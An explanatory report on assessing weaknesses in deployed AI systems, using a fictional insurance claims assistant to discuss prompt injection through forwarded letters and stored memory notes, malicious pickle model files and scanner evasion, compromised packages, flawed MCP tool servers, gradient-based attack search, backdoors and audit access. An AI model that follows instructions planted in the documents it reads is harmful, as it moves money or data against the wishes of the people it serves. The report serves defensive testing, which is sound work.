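# Finding and ranking weaknesses in deployed AI systems: architecture, training data and configuration

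## What a weakness in an AI deployment is

An AI deployment is a trained model together with the software, data, tools, accounts and settings through which people use it. A weakness is a property of the model, its data or its setup that can produce wrong or exploitable behaviour. An organisation that runs a deployment needs to find the deployment's weaknesses, judge which matter most and spend its limited budget on those. This work borrows from both security testing and quality control, because an attacker may be able to exploit the same weakness that misleads a customer.

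### The claims assistant

A fictional insurer runs a claims assistant that reads customers' e-mails and policy documents, looks up claims in a database, remembers earlier contacts, sends e-mail and approves refunds of up to £500. The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how probable each possible next token is. Training sets these weights by running the model on a large body of text, comparing each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

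The insurer avoided most of that expense by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, in this case several thousand old e-mails with the replies that human claims handlers had written. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that in generative AI different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. The insurer is in that position and has never seen the text that shaped most of its assistant's behaviour.

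In daily use the weights stay fixed, but the contents of the context window, the text that the model can read at one time, change. The insurer's software refills the window for each e-mail. It starts with the system prompt, a page of standing instructions in plain English, and then adds the customer's message, notes from earlier contacts and some passages from the policy documents. Engineers call fetching these passages retrieval. The model can also act by writing a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software then runs the matching tool, such as the database lookup or the refund function, and puts the result back into the context window for the next step. A deployment in which the model chooses and carries out actions this way is an agent.

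### Weakness, vulnerability, attack and failure

Software security distinguishes a type of flaw from a specific instance of it. *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, explains that a type of flaw, such as SQL injection, has a CWE number, while a specific vulnerability in a specific product receives a CVE number once it becomes public. Under this definition, a weakness is a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. NIST's glossary entry *weakness* also lists a looser definition, a "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior". This suits AI better because the characteristic that causes trouble is often one the developer wanted.

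A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can reach and use. An attack is an attempt to use a vulnerability, whether or not it succeeds. A failure is a wrong result, which can happen without an attacker.

Suppose that the assistant sometimes treats a request anywhere in its context window as though the insurer had made it. On Monday a customer forwards a letter in which her repair garage asks her to release an outstanding £180. The assistant calls the refund tool and sends her £180 that her policy does not cover. On Tuesday a man who has heard about this deliberately puts a similar request in a letter, a method known as prompt injection, and the assistant pays him too. The first payment was a failure without an attack and the second was the result of a successful attack, although the insurer changed nothing in between. The weakness was a vulnerability on both days, because anyone can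 e-mail the assistant.

Testers tend to receive evidence of an attack and have to work back to the weakness behind it. Blocking the wording of Tuesday's letter would protect the insurer from that letter only. Identifying the weakness is hard even for specialists. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the CWE list, says that as of version 4.20 it is still difficult to tell common AI attacks from the weaknesses beneath them. Vendors also disagree about the boundary. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' policies for accepting and rewarding reports of flaws, found that most policies that mention data poisoning or model theft accept reports of them, but that seven vendors exclude an "attack" when it results from expected model behaviour. That exclusion may be reasonable for a vendor deciding which reports to reward, but the insurer loses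 money whether or not the model behaved as its developer expected.

### Three places where weaknesses arise

Some weaknesses come from the architecture, the way the model is built and takes in text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, in which a database runs untrusted input as a command. The assistant receives the garage's letter and the insurer's system prompt as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that it will follow only the insurer's instructions.

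Other weaknesses come from the training data. For example, an insurer might fine-tune a model on replies from claims handlers who waived the excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) whenever someone mentioned a solicitor, though no rule told them to. If the model learns this habit, customers who never mention a solicitor will pay more, and anyone who notices the pattern can exploit it.

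Configuration covers how the insurer set the system up and connected it. For instance, the assistant's database login can read every customer's file, although each task requires only one file. An administrator chose that permission and can narrow it in an afternoon.

These places overlap. A model follows instructions because its developer trained it to, so the single-channel problem comes partly from training. Settings can also change the model itself. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights at lower precision (such as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers) so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites research in which the side effects of this conversion trigger behaviour that an attacker wants. An operator who quantises a model to save money could therefore activate a fault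 that somebody else put into the weights. Separating the places still helps in assigning the work, because the insurer can correct a permission or clean its own fine-tuning examples but cannot rebuild the model it downloaded.

### How a learned weakness differs from a bug

Smith and Ingram's examples include an ordinary bug (CVE-2023-29374) in LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software. An arithmetic component used a Python function that executes code, so an attacker could run any code through it. Such a flaw is in identifiable lines of code. An engineer can usually reproduce it with the same input, correct those lines and release a new version.

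The solicitor habit is spread across the model's weights, mixed with everything else the model learned from the same e-mails, so it can't be traced to a line of code. The same e-mail can also produce different replies, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software commonly draws from them at random. If the habit shows in 3% of runs, a tester who sends twenty suitable e-mails has a 54% chance (0.97^20) of seeing nothing wrong, while an insurer that handles 2,000 such e-mails a day will encounter the problem about sixty times daily. Failure to reproduce the problem, which often closes a bug report, is therefore very weak evidence that it is absent. Repair is also less final than it is for a bug in code. Further training on corrected replies might reduce the rate to a fraction of a percent, and might disturb some other behaviour that nobody thought to check.

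A learned weakness can also outlive the model in which it first appeared. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI contrasts this with bugs that show up in a test score and "point back to a specific change". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal, the score that marks some answers as better than others, had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The remaining mentions occurred because the habit had spread beyond it. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins,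 Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI as explaining that later training can reinforce a rewarded tic, especially when developers reuse the model's own outputs as training material.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the company also added a line about goblins to the system prompt of Codex, its coding tool, for GPT-5.5. This setting compensated for a training fault, and anyone who ran the same model without it would have seen the habit return. The account comes from OpenAI alone, though no one else has the training records. A tendency to waive the excess would be harder to detect than mentions of goblins because it has no keyword to search for, so it could presumably persist through several versions of a model before anyone noticed.

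The contrast with bugs has limits, because some software faults depend on timing and appear only occasionally, and some flaws in conventional system designs persist for many product generations.

### Sorting by component and sorting by attack

Anyone searching a deployment for weaknesses needs a way to decide where to look. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, July 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, breaks a generative system into components and records where and how vulnerabilities arise in each. It covers the training data, tokenisation (cutting text into tokens), the transformer layers (stacked calculations that relate the tokens to one another and yield a prediction) and the deployment interfaces. In the claims assistant, those interfaces include the context window, the retrieval of policy passages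 and the boundary between the system prompt and the customer's words. The report identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally unlike traditional software flaws, and the researchers judge that training data carries the greatest overall risk.

Their more important claim is that many of these vulnerabilities are "only partially patchable". The vulnerabilities arise from statistical learning and from basic properties of the data and the architecture, so they can persist across model versions and deployments. Alhajjar and colleagues therefore recommend compensating controls, which limit the harm without removing the weakness. These include architectural safeguards, checks on where data came from, and continuous monitoring.

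The claim fits the garage's letter well. The insurer cannot give its model a separate channel for instructions, but it can require a member of staff to confirm any refund that follows from a forwarded document, which reduces the loss without removing the weakness. The claim does not apply to the database login, which the insurer can simply correct. The solicitor habit falls in between, because the insurer owns those training examples and can clean them, but must then fine-tune and test the model again. How patchable a weakness is therefore depends partly on who is trying to patch it. "Many" is also vague, and does not mean all 31 classes.

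The number 31 depends on how finely the researchers divided the subject. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for rating AI risk, lists more than 120 vulnerabilities in 29 groups, but its list also covers missing log data and failures to call in a human reviewer. No scheme is generally accepted yet. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the existing efforts as incomplete or inconsistent, and adds that a list of vulnerabilities does not explain how attackers exploit them.

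Vassilev and colleagues had started from the attack. Their taxonomy, which NIST published in March 2025, sorts attacks along five dimensions:

- the type of system, predictive (a model that classifies or forecasts) or generative
- the stage of the life cycle at which the attack takes place, chiefly training or deployment
- the attacker's goal: to disrupt the service, to make it produce wrong results, to extract private information or, with generative systems, to get around restrictions on misuse
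- the attacker's access, which may extend to the training data, the model, the documents it reads or only the ability to send it queries
- the attacker's knowledge, from complete (white-box) to little or none (black-box)

In the NIST taxonomy, Tuesday's letter is an attack on a generative system at the deployment stage. The attacker wants a wrong result, controls a document that the model will read and knows nothing about the model's internals. Alhajjar and colleagues' method would classify the same event by the component that allowed it, either the context window or the prompt boundary. Monday's mistaken refund falls outside the NIST taxonomy because Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude inaccuracy and other failures that occur without an adversary. They also leave conventional cyber attacks to other taxonomies.

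Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that sorting attacks by the attacker's goal lists the same attack repeatedly. Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has three identifiers in the NIST report. They instead sort attacks by technical method into eleven types. Their list is easier to learn, but the repetition is somewhat useful to test designers, who need to know what the attacker wants and can access before writing a test case. Sorting by component is more natural for someone inspecting a system part by part.

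### The case for looking at ordinary software first

Many security practitioners would say that the focus on the model is misplaced, because most real breaches exploit ordinary faults in the software around it. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, argue that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. They report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files abused a storage format that can run code when loaded, so loading a model was enough to put the victim's computer at risk. A committee of the US National Academies, writing about tests of AI systems for the Air Force, also judged that the most likely risks come through cyber access to the AI components. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*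 (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) found that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI were infeasible, because they required too much knowledge and relied on impractical routes.

These arguments are weaker for an assistant that reads e-mail. Smith and Ingram's comparison applies only if the attacker already has cyber access, and gaining it is often the difficult part. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues dismissed required detailed knowledge of the target, whereas Tuesday's thief needed only an e-mail account and a plausible letter.

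More practical does not mean more frequent, either. Settling the dispute would require counts of real incidents sorted by cause, but Smith and Ingram offer examples and professional experience instead. Any such count would also need a rule for incidents with more than one cause. One of their examples is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which the documents that guide the model could lead to data theft. Both the model's handling of text and the access the product gave it contributed, so an analyst could defensibly classify the flaw under either cause.

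## Listing the parts and checking those that come from outside

The insurer cannot test parts of the claims assistant that it does not know about, so the work begins with listing every part. For ordinary programs, software teams often keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), which records each component and its supplier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which argued in 2023 that AI models and their data belong in the same record. An SBOM that includes them is an AI bill of materials.

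The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on minimum contents for an AI system's software bill of materials (SBOM), grouped into seven clusters. One cluster describes the SBOM itself, and the others cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The entries for a model include its producer, its version, any earlier model from which it was fine-tuned, and a hash, which is a short string calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. These entries supplement those for ordinary software, for which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is the current guidance.

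For testing, the insurer should also list its system prompt and every account the assistant uses. Changing one sentence in the prompt can alter every reply, and the accounts determine how much a misled model can reach. Engineers' memories are unreliable, so the list should draw on configuration files, installed packages, logins issued by administrators, outgoing network connections and suppliers' invoices. Each of these will turn up parts that the others miss.

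### Drawing the data flows

The list does not show how a stranger's words could turn into a payment. For that the insurer draws an arrow wherever one part passes data to another, including services outside the company, and marks each point where untrusted material enters or an action leaves. For the claims assistant the result looks like this, if its e-mail tool comes from an open-source project:

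| Part | Who supplies it | Untrusted material entering | Action leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model file | Outside developer | Unknown training text, possibly code | None |
| Fine-tuning e-mails | Insurer's archive | Customers' own words | None |
| System prompt | Insurer's staff | None, if only staff can edit it | None |
| Inbox | Anyone | Every message and attachment | None |
| Policy documents | Insurer's staff | None, if only staff can upload | None |
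| Claims database and its login | Insurer | Descriptions that customers typed | Reads any customer's file |
| Memory of earlier contacts | The assistant | Text carried over from old e-mails | Writes notes for later use |
| E-mail tool | Open-source project | Outside code and its updates | Sends a message to any address |
| Refund tool | Insurer's engineers | Payee and amount that the model chose | Pays up to £500 |
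| Connecting code and packages | Insurer and many outsiders | Outside code and its updates | Opens network connections |

The database and the memory both contain text from outsiders, although they look internal. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainFuzzer* that an agent can store one tool's output and later feed it to another, so an attacker's route to a sensitive action may cross several tools. For example, a customer might write in March that her garage will collect all future payments, and the assistant might save that as a note. When she files a claim in May, the note enters the context window looking like the insurer's own record. A tester who examined only the May e-mail would find nothing wrong.

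It therefore helps to start at each action and follow the arrows backwards. In the table, outsiders' text can reach the context window from the inbox, the database and the memory, and the model can send e-mail or pay money. These three sources and two actions make six routes to test before anyone considers the model file or the packages.

RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* is useful for checking the list for omissions. It lists retrieval paths, tools, connecting code, accounts, hosting and output handling as the places where high-risk systems usually fail. It also claims that most real-world failures begin in the connecting code, but gives no count to support this. The connecting code fills the context window and runs the model's tool requests. It is easy to leave off the list because the insurer's own engineers wrote it and may not think of it as a component.

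### Model files that run code

Loading a model file can run malicious code. Many model files use pickle, a format that Python's developers designed for saving almost any kind of object. A pickle file holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python executes them in order when it loads the file. Some instructions supply values, one kind looks up a function by name, and another calls that function with the values. Model files normally use these instructions to call a function that builds an array of numbers, but an attacker can instead name a function that runs an operating-system command. The command runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, before the model has answered anything, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

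Smith and Ingram describe a problem similar to pickle's in Keras, a library for building models, whose files can contain small custom functions as Python code. Keras added a safe mode to block these functions, but for compatibility it still loads files from version 2.12 or earlier in the old way. An attacker can therefore bypass this protection in an up-to-date library by supplying an old-style file.

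Safer formats store no instructions. A file in the safetensors format begins with a plain-text header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The loader copies these numbers into memory without running any code from the file. However, some models come with separate Python code that defines their architecture, and a loader with permission to run that code will do so even if the weights file is safe. A safe format also doesn't prevent backdoors in the weights, because a backdoor is learned behaviour and contains no code.

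If a model is available only as a pickle file, the insurer can scan the file before loading it. A typical scanner reads the instructions without executing them, lists the functions the file would call and compares them with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. It can miss an attack that uses a harmless-looking function to reach a dangerous one. It can also fail on a damaged file that Python will still execute up to the point of damage. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, cite research in which malicious files evaded the scanner PickleScan. Smith and Ingram note that malicious pickle models were still turning up on Hugging Face in early 2025 despite the site's countermeasures. Because scanners judge a file by the functions it calls, they can also flag harmless files that use functions an attacker could use. A stricter list therefore blocks more attacks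 but also more harmless models.

The insurer can avoid much of this by choosing a safetensors version. If there isn't one, an engineer can load the pickle file once on an isolated machine with no passwords and no network connection, save the weights as safetensors and record the new file's hash.

### How far flagged models spread

Scanning helps only if developers act on the results. To test whether they do, Nguyen and colleagues started from Insights DB, the security company Protect AI's database of scan results for models on Hugging Face. In January 2026 it contained 16,977 flagged model identifiers, with threats in three categories. Deserialisation threats are code that runs when someone loads the file. Backdoor threats are hidden changes to the model's architecture that manipulate its output when a trigger appears. Runtime threats are unsafe operations that run while the model is answering.

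The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for each identifier as an exact string and downloaded every file that contained one. They traced fine-tuned descendants through the tags in which developers declare a parent model, and searched the code of Spaces, the applications that Hugging Face hosts for its users. They found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) in GitHub code, spread over 5,040 repositories, and 657 of them in 1,239 Spaces. The most frequently mentioned was a dummy model that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. The most frequently mentioned real model, which classifies opinions as positive or negative, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. It had 24 fine-tuned descendants, of which only four had moved to safetensors.

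Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files to see how developers load these models. None of the recurring patterns checked the model's hash or origin. Some code had conditions around the loading step, but these were for choosing which model to load or checking whether a copy was already on disk. In the frameworks they examined in detail, 553 of 554 loading paths met the conditions for the flaw the scanner had reported.

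That last figure probably overstates the danger. The researchers counted a call to PyTorch's loading function as unsafe if the programmer had left out the setting that restricts code, but PyTorch has applied that restriction by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Some of those calls would be harmless on an up-to-date installation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the larger totals have limits too. A model's name in a file does not prove that anyone loads it, the scanner's labels may be wrong, and the study confirmed no exploitation. The study measured only possible exposure, but by that measure a public warning does not keep a model out of use.

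The insurer can look up its base model in the same database in a few minutes. It should also look up the model's parents, because 57 of the flagged models had a parent that was also flagged.

### Compromised packages

The assistant also depends on software packages that its engineers download from public indexes, often automatically. Late in 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main Python index. PyTorch's test releases depended on a genuine package of that name from PyTorch's own index, but as Smith and Ingram explain, Python's installer installed the main index's version when both indexes had one. Developers who installed a test release got the attacker's version, which copied their usernames, files from their home directories, and their environment variables, where developers often keep passwords.

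Nguyen and colleagues mention a later attack on Ultralytics, which publishes the YOLO image-recognition software. The attackers altered the code that downloads and loads models so that it ran a cryptocurrency miner. A scan of the model file would not have detected this, because the malicious code was in the loader. The usual protection is a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package and makes the installer reject anything else. A lock file protects against substitution only if the recorded version was sound.

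### Flaws in the code of tool servers

The insurer's e-mail tool comes from a tool server, a program that offers an agent actions or data. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In October, Divya (2026) reported on flaws in 118 MCP servers in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*. The figures come from *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), a study named after the testing program its researchers wrote. The 253 flaws affected 343 tools because one piece of faulty code can serve several tools.

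ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a file tool that opens a document outside its permitted folder does not crash. Ananto and colleagues therefore check each tool against the description that its server publishes to tell models how the tool works. If an argument is described as "file within the workspace", the tool should refuse any other file. A language model reads the description, selects suitable checks from a set of 74 and proposes starting inputs. ToFu then varies the inputs for 60 seconds per tool, at a median of about 43 calls a second. Fixed code, not a language model, judges whether the tool violated its description. On Python servers, ToFu can observe which files, network addresses and programs the tool used. On other servers, it mostly has to infer a violation when the tool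 accepts an input that it should have rejected.

The researchers began with 13,875 entries in a public catalogue of MCP projects. After removing duplicates, little-used projects and projects in languages ToFu could not handle, they had 1,404 repositories with at least one tool. Only 273 of these could be built and would complete at least one call. ToFu produced 508 candidate flaws. A manual review rejected 103 as not vulnerable and 152 as duplicates, leaving 253.

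Many of the 253 flaws are minor. In 115 cases the tool returned hostile text without neutralising it, which matters mainly if another program, such as a web page, might execute the text. Another 58 let an attacker write false entries in a log. The 64 path traversals, in which a tool reaches files outside its folder, are more serious for an insurer. An e-mail tool with this flaw could attach a password file to a message. Only three flaws allowed an attacker to run operating-system commands.

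Whether these flaws are vulnerabilities depends on the deployment. Ananto and colleagues fed hostile arguments directly to the tools and left open how an attacker would get them there. They did show that this can be easy, because in six widely used agent frameworks, the framework ran a tool request when the model simply repeated text in that format. Developers therefore cannot assume that a tool's arguments are safe just because a model wrote them.

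The share of faulty tools is also uncertain. It is 10% if all 3,405 tools on the 273 servers are counted, but ToFu could not run many of them. It executed about 1,500 in each of three repeat runs, and the share is closer to 23% if only that many are counted. The sample leans towards servers that work without an account, since many of the others failed at login. A company's e-mail and payment tools nearly always need accounts, so the results are least informative about the servers an insurer would probably use.

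Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the same servers. At least one of the five flagged 198 servers, and ToFu agreed on 110 of them. Some of the disagreement came from servers that would not run properly, which stops ToFu but not a program that only reads code. Some came from different definitions. When a tool for running scripts ran a script, one analyser counted it as a confirmed exploit, but ToFu treated it as the tool doing its job. The insurer should record such a tool as a powerful action in its table, whichever definition it accepts. Ananto and colleagues report that *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) also found wide disagreement between scanners.

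Totals from unchecked scans therefore mean little. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* reports 17,558 vulnerabilities from an AI agent's first run over about 19,000 MCP repositories. Half of ToFu's candidates were rejected on review, and there is no reason to expect an AI agent's first run to be more accurate.

The insurer could run a fuzzer and a code scanner on its own e-mail tool and have an engineer check the results. It should run these tests on an isolated machine with a test mailbox, because four servers damaged Ananto and colleagues' test computer during their study, one of them by deleting files outside its workspace.

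### Where the inventory goes wrong

The list is accurate when it is completed, but a month later an administrator might connect a calendar server for a trial and tell nobody, or an agent from an abandoned pilot might still have a working login. The insurer can catch many such discrepancies by regularly comparing the list with the running system. MCP servers return a list of their tools on request, so a short script can fetch the current tools each night and raise an alert for any missing from the inventory. The script only checks servers that someone has added to it, so logins and network connections need the same comparison.

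Updates are harder to notice because the name in the inventory stays the same. MCP Directory's *MCP Security 2026* (2026) calls postmark-mcp the first confirmed malicious MCP package. It let agents send e-mail, and it worked as expected until an update in 2025 made it send a hidden copy of every message to its developer. A model's name on Hugging Face likewise points to a repository whose owner can replace the files, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the site advises users to specify the exact revision. Staying on one revision also keeps its flaws, so someone has to review new releases and decide when to move. If a tool server runs on a supplier's machines, the insurer can't hold it to one version, but it can record the tool descriptions, repeat its tests on a schedule and ask for a contract that requires notice of changes.

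Some entries will lack information because the supplier will not provide it. A developer can publish a model's weights and disclose almost nothing about its training data. The G7 guidance is voluntary, so it gives the insurer little leverage. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) points to parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act, which are not voluntary. The G7 guidance does allow someone other than a component's maker to write its bill of materials, so the insurer can write the record for its base model itself. When the producer gives no version, the G7 group asks whoever writes the record to state that it is unknown. The same practice suits datasets, because a later reader could mistake a blank for an oversight. Alhajjar and colleagues judged that training data carries the greatest overall risk, so "unknown" in that field is a serious finding.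 The insurer then has to choose a better-documented model or accept that it can examine the effects of that data only by testing how the model behaves.

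## Choosing who tests, with what access and how many times

The insurer now has six routes to test and a base model of unknown origin. Before testing them, it has to choose who will run the tests, what the testers may see and how many attempts they will make. These choices limit what the tests can find, so they determine how far the insurer can trust a clean result.

### Six ways of looking

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) described developers' usual testing methods in *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (2024). They include benchmarks, reviews by staff from several disciplines, and red teaming, which means trying, as an attacker would, to make a system fail or misbehave. An insurer can use the same methods on a smaller scale and add document review, automated scanning and an outside audit.

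| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Excessive permissions, missing rules, data of unknown origin | Anything the documents omit or get wrong | A few days of skilled reading |
| Automated scanning | Known kinds of flaw in code, files and settings | Behaviour learned in training | Minutes of computing, then hours of checking alerts |
| Fixed benchmark | Changes between versions on known problems | New attacks and faults peculiar to one deployment | Little, once someone has built it |
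| Human red teaming | Attacks that combine several parts or exploit business rules | Rare failures, because people make few attempts | Skilled staff for days or weeks |
| Red teaming by AI models | Variants of an attack, and failures that need hundreds of tries | Goals that nobody gave the attacking model | Model usage, then checking of results |
| Outside audit | Faults that insiders overlook or excuse | Anything beyond the agreed scope and access | Fees, plus staff time to arrange access |

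Document review is a sensible start because its findings guide the other work. A reviewer might find that company rules require a second signature on refunds above £200, but that nobody built this requirement into the refund tool. Scanning is also cheap, but the insurer has to budget for checking the alerts, since Ananto and colleagues reviewed their fuzzer's candidates and rejected half of them.

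A fixed benchmark is a set of test inputs with a rule for marking the replies. In spring 2026, Naik (2026) ran more than 26,500 evaluations of seven models using prompts from RedBench, a public collection. The study is self-published, but it shows how much testing one person can now automate. A general collection is unlikely to include a garage's letter asking for £180, so the insurer would learn more from a benchmark built from its own past e-mails. Benchmarks made of single messages also miss attacks that develop over a conversation. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) describes one in which the attacker moves towards a forbidden request in small, harmless-looking steps.

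Human testers are better than AI models at noticing how parts of a system combine, while models are better at repetition. A person might realise, for instance, that a note saved in an assistant's memory in March could redirect a payment in May. In the automated attacks that GAO describes, two or more generative systems work together to reword a request, judge the reply and try again until something succeeds. A person could therefore find the route through the memory and leave a model to write several hundred versions of the note.

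An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, and either the owner or an outsider can carry it out. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticising the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The insurer has the same conflict of interest if the manager who promised to launch the assistant also decides whether it passed. An outsider reduces this conflict but may see less of the system than an employee would.

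### What each level of access makes testable

A tester with query access only can send the claims assistant e-mails and read its replies. This is enough for benchmarks, manual attacks and automated searches that use only the replies. A tester who can also read the logs and settings can see intermediate steps. Suppose an attacker's e-mail gets the assistant to request a refund, a spending limit blocks the request, and the reply is a polite refusal. A tester who sees only the reply would record a pass, although the model obeyed the attacker and would have paid a refund below the limit.

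Access to weights or training data allows still other tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls query access black-box and full access to a model's internals white-box. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the probabilities of possible tokens. The paper treats information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including code, documents, training data and internal test results, as a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. A tester can have one kind of access without the other. For example, the insurer has its base model's weights but not that model's training data.

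Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they are unlikely to guess the rare phrase that triggers a backdoor. Queries also test the whole system at once, so if a filter stops an attack, testers cannot tell whether the model alone would have resisted it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The model's explanations of its answers are also unreliable, because they often do not match how it reached them.

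White-box access makes the search for attacks much more efficient. Training relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the model's weights would change its output. A tester can use the same calculation on the input to estimate which changes would make a harmful reply more likely. A program can then use the gradients to choose promising token swaps and try them, since tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted slightly like the colour of a pixel. The resulting text often looks like nonsense, so a human tester would be unlikely to write it.

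This matters to the insurer because testers restricted to queries would be weaker than a determined attacker, who can download the same open-weight base model, run such a search on it and e-mail the results to the assistant. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on open models.

Access to training data can save even more work. A tester relying on queries would have to suspect the solicitor habit and then send many matched pairs of e-mails to find it. Someone with the fine-tuning examples could search for "solicitor" and count how often the handlers waived the excess.

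*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system. Queries give concrete evidence about the particular system, work for any type of model and show how that system would behave in practice. The weights alone wouldn't show whether the refund tool pays out. This is compatible with the case against relying on queries alone. Casper and colleagues also argue that studying a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is the more doubtful part of their argument. They acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that researchers have yet to scale a thorough analysis to large models. For now, white-box access is more useful to the insurer for finding failures than for ruling them out.

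Casper and colleagues also conclude that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results. If a supplier gives the insurer a favourable audit report that omits this information, the insurer cannot tell whether the auditors could have found a backdoor.

### Secrecy and embedded evaluators

Developers fear that auditors will leak their weights or methods. Leaked weights could help a competitor or let a criminal remove the model's safeguards. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals.

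As precautions, Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer run auditors' analyses on its own servers without releasing the weights, or give auditors a mock model to use when writing tests for the real one. They also suggest hosting auditors in a secure room, as nuclear facilities host international inspectors, and binding them by contract. Running analyses on the developer's servers is not yet a complete solution, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some results. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

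The insurer mainly needs to protect its customers' information. Auditors could use invented e-mails for most tests, but they need real ones to find the solicitor habit, preferably tested on the insurer's own machines. Official guidance on this is limited, even for governments. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that US federal guidance did not clearly explain how agencies should audit AI systems that process sensitive information.

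In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

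OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes the company as offering model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's access as much more restricted than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that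 the pilot falls short of the pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors.

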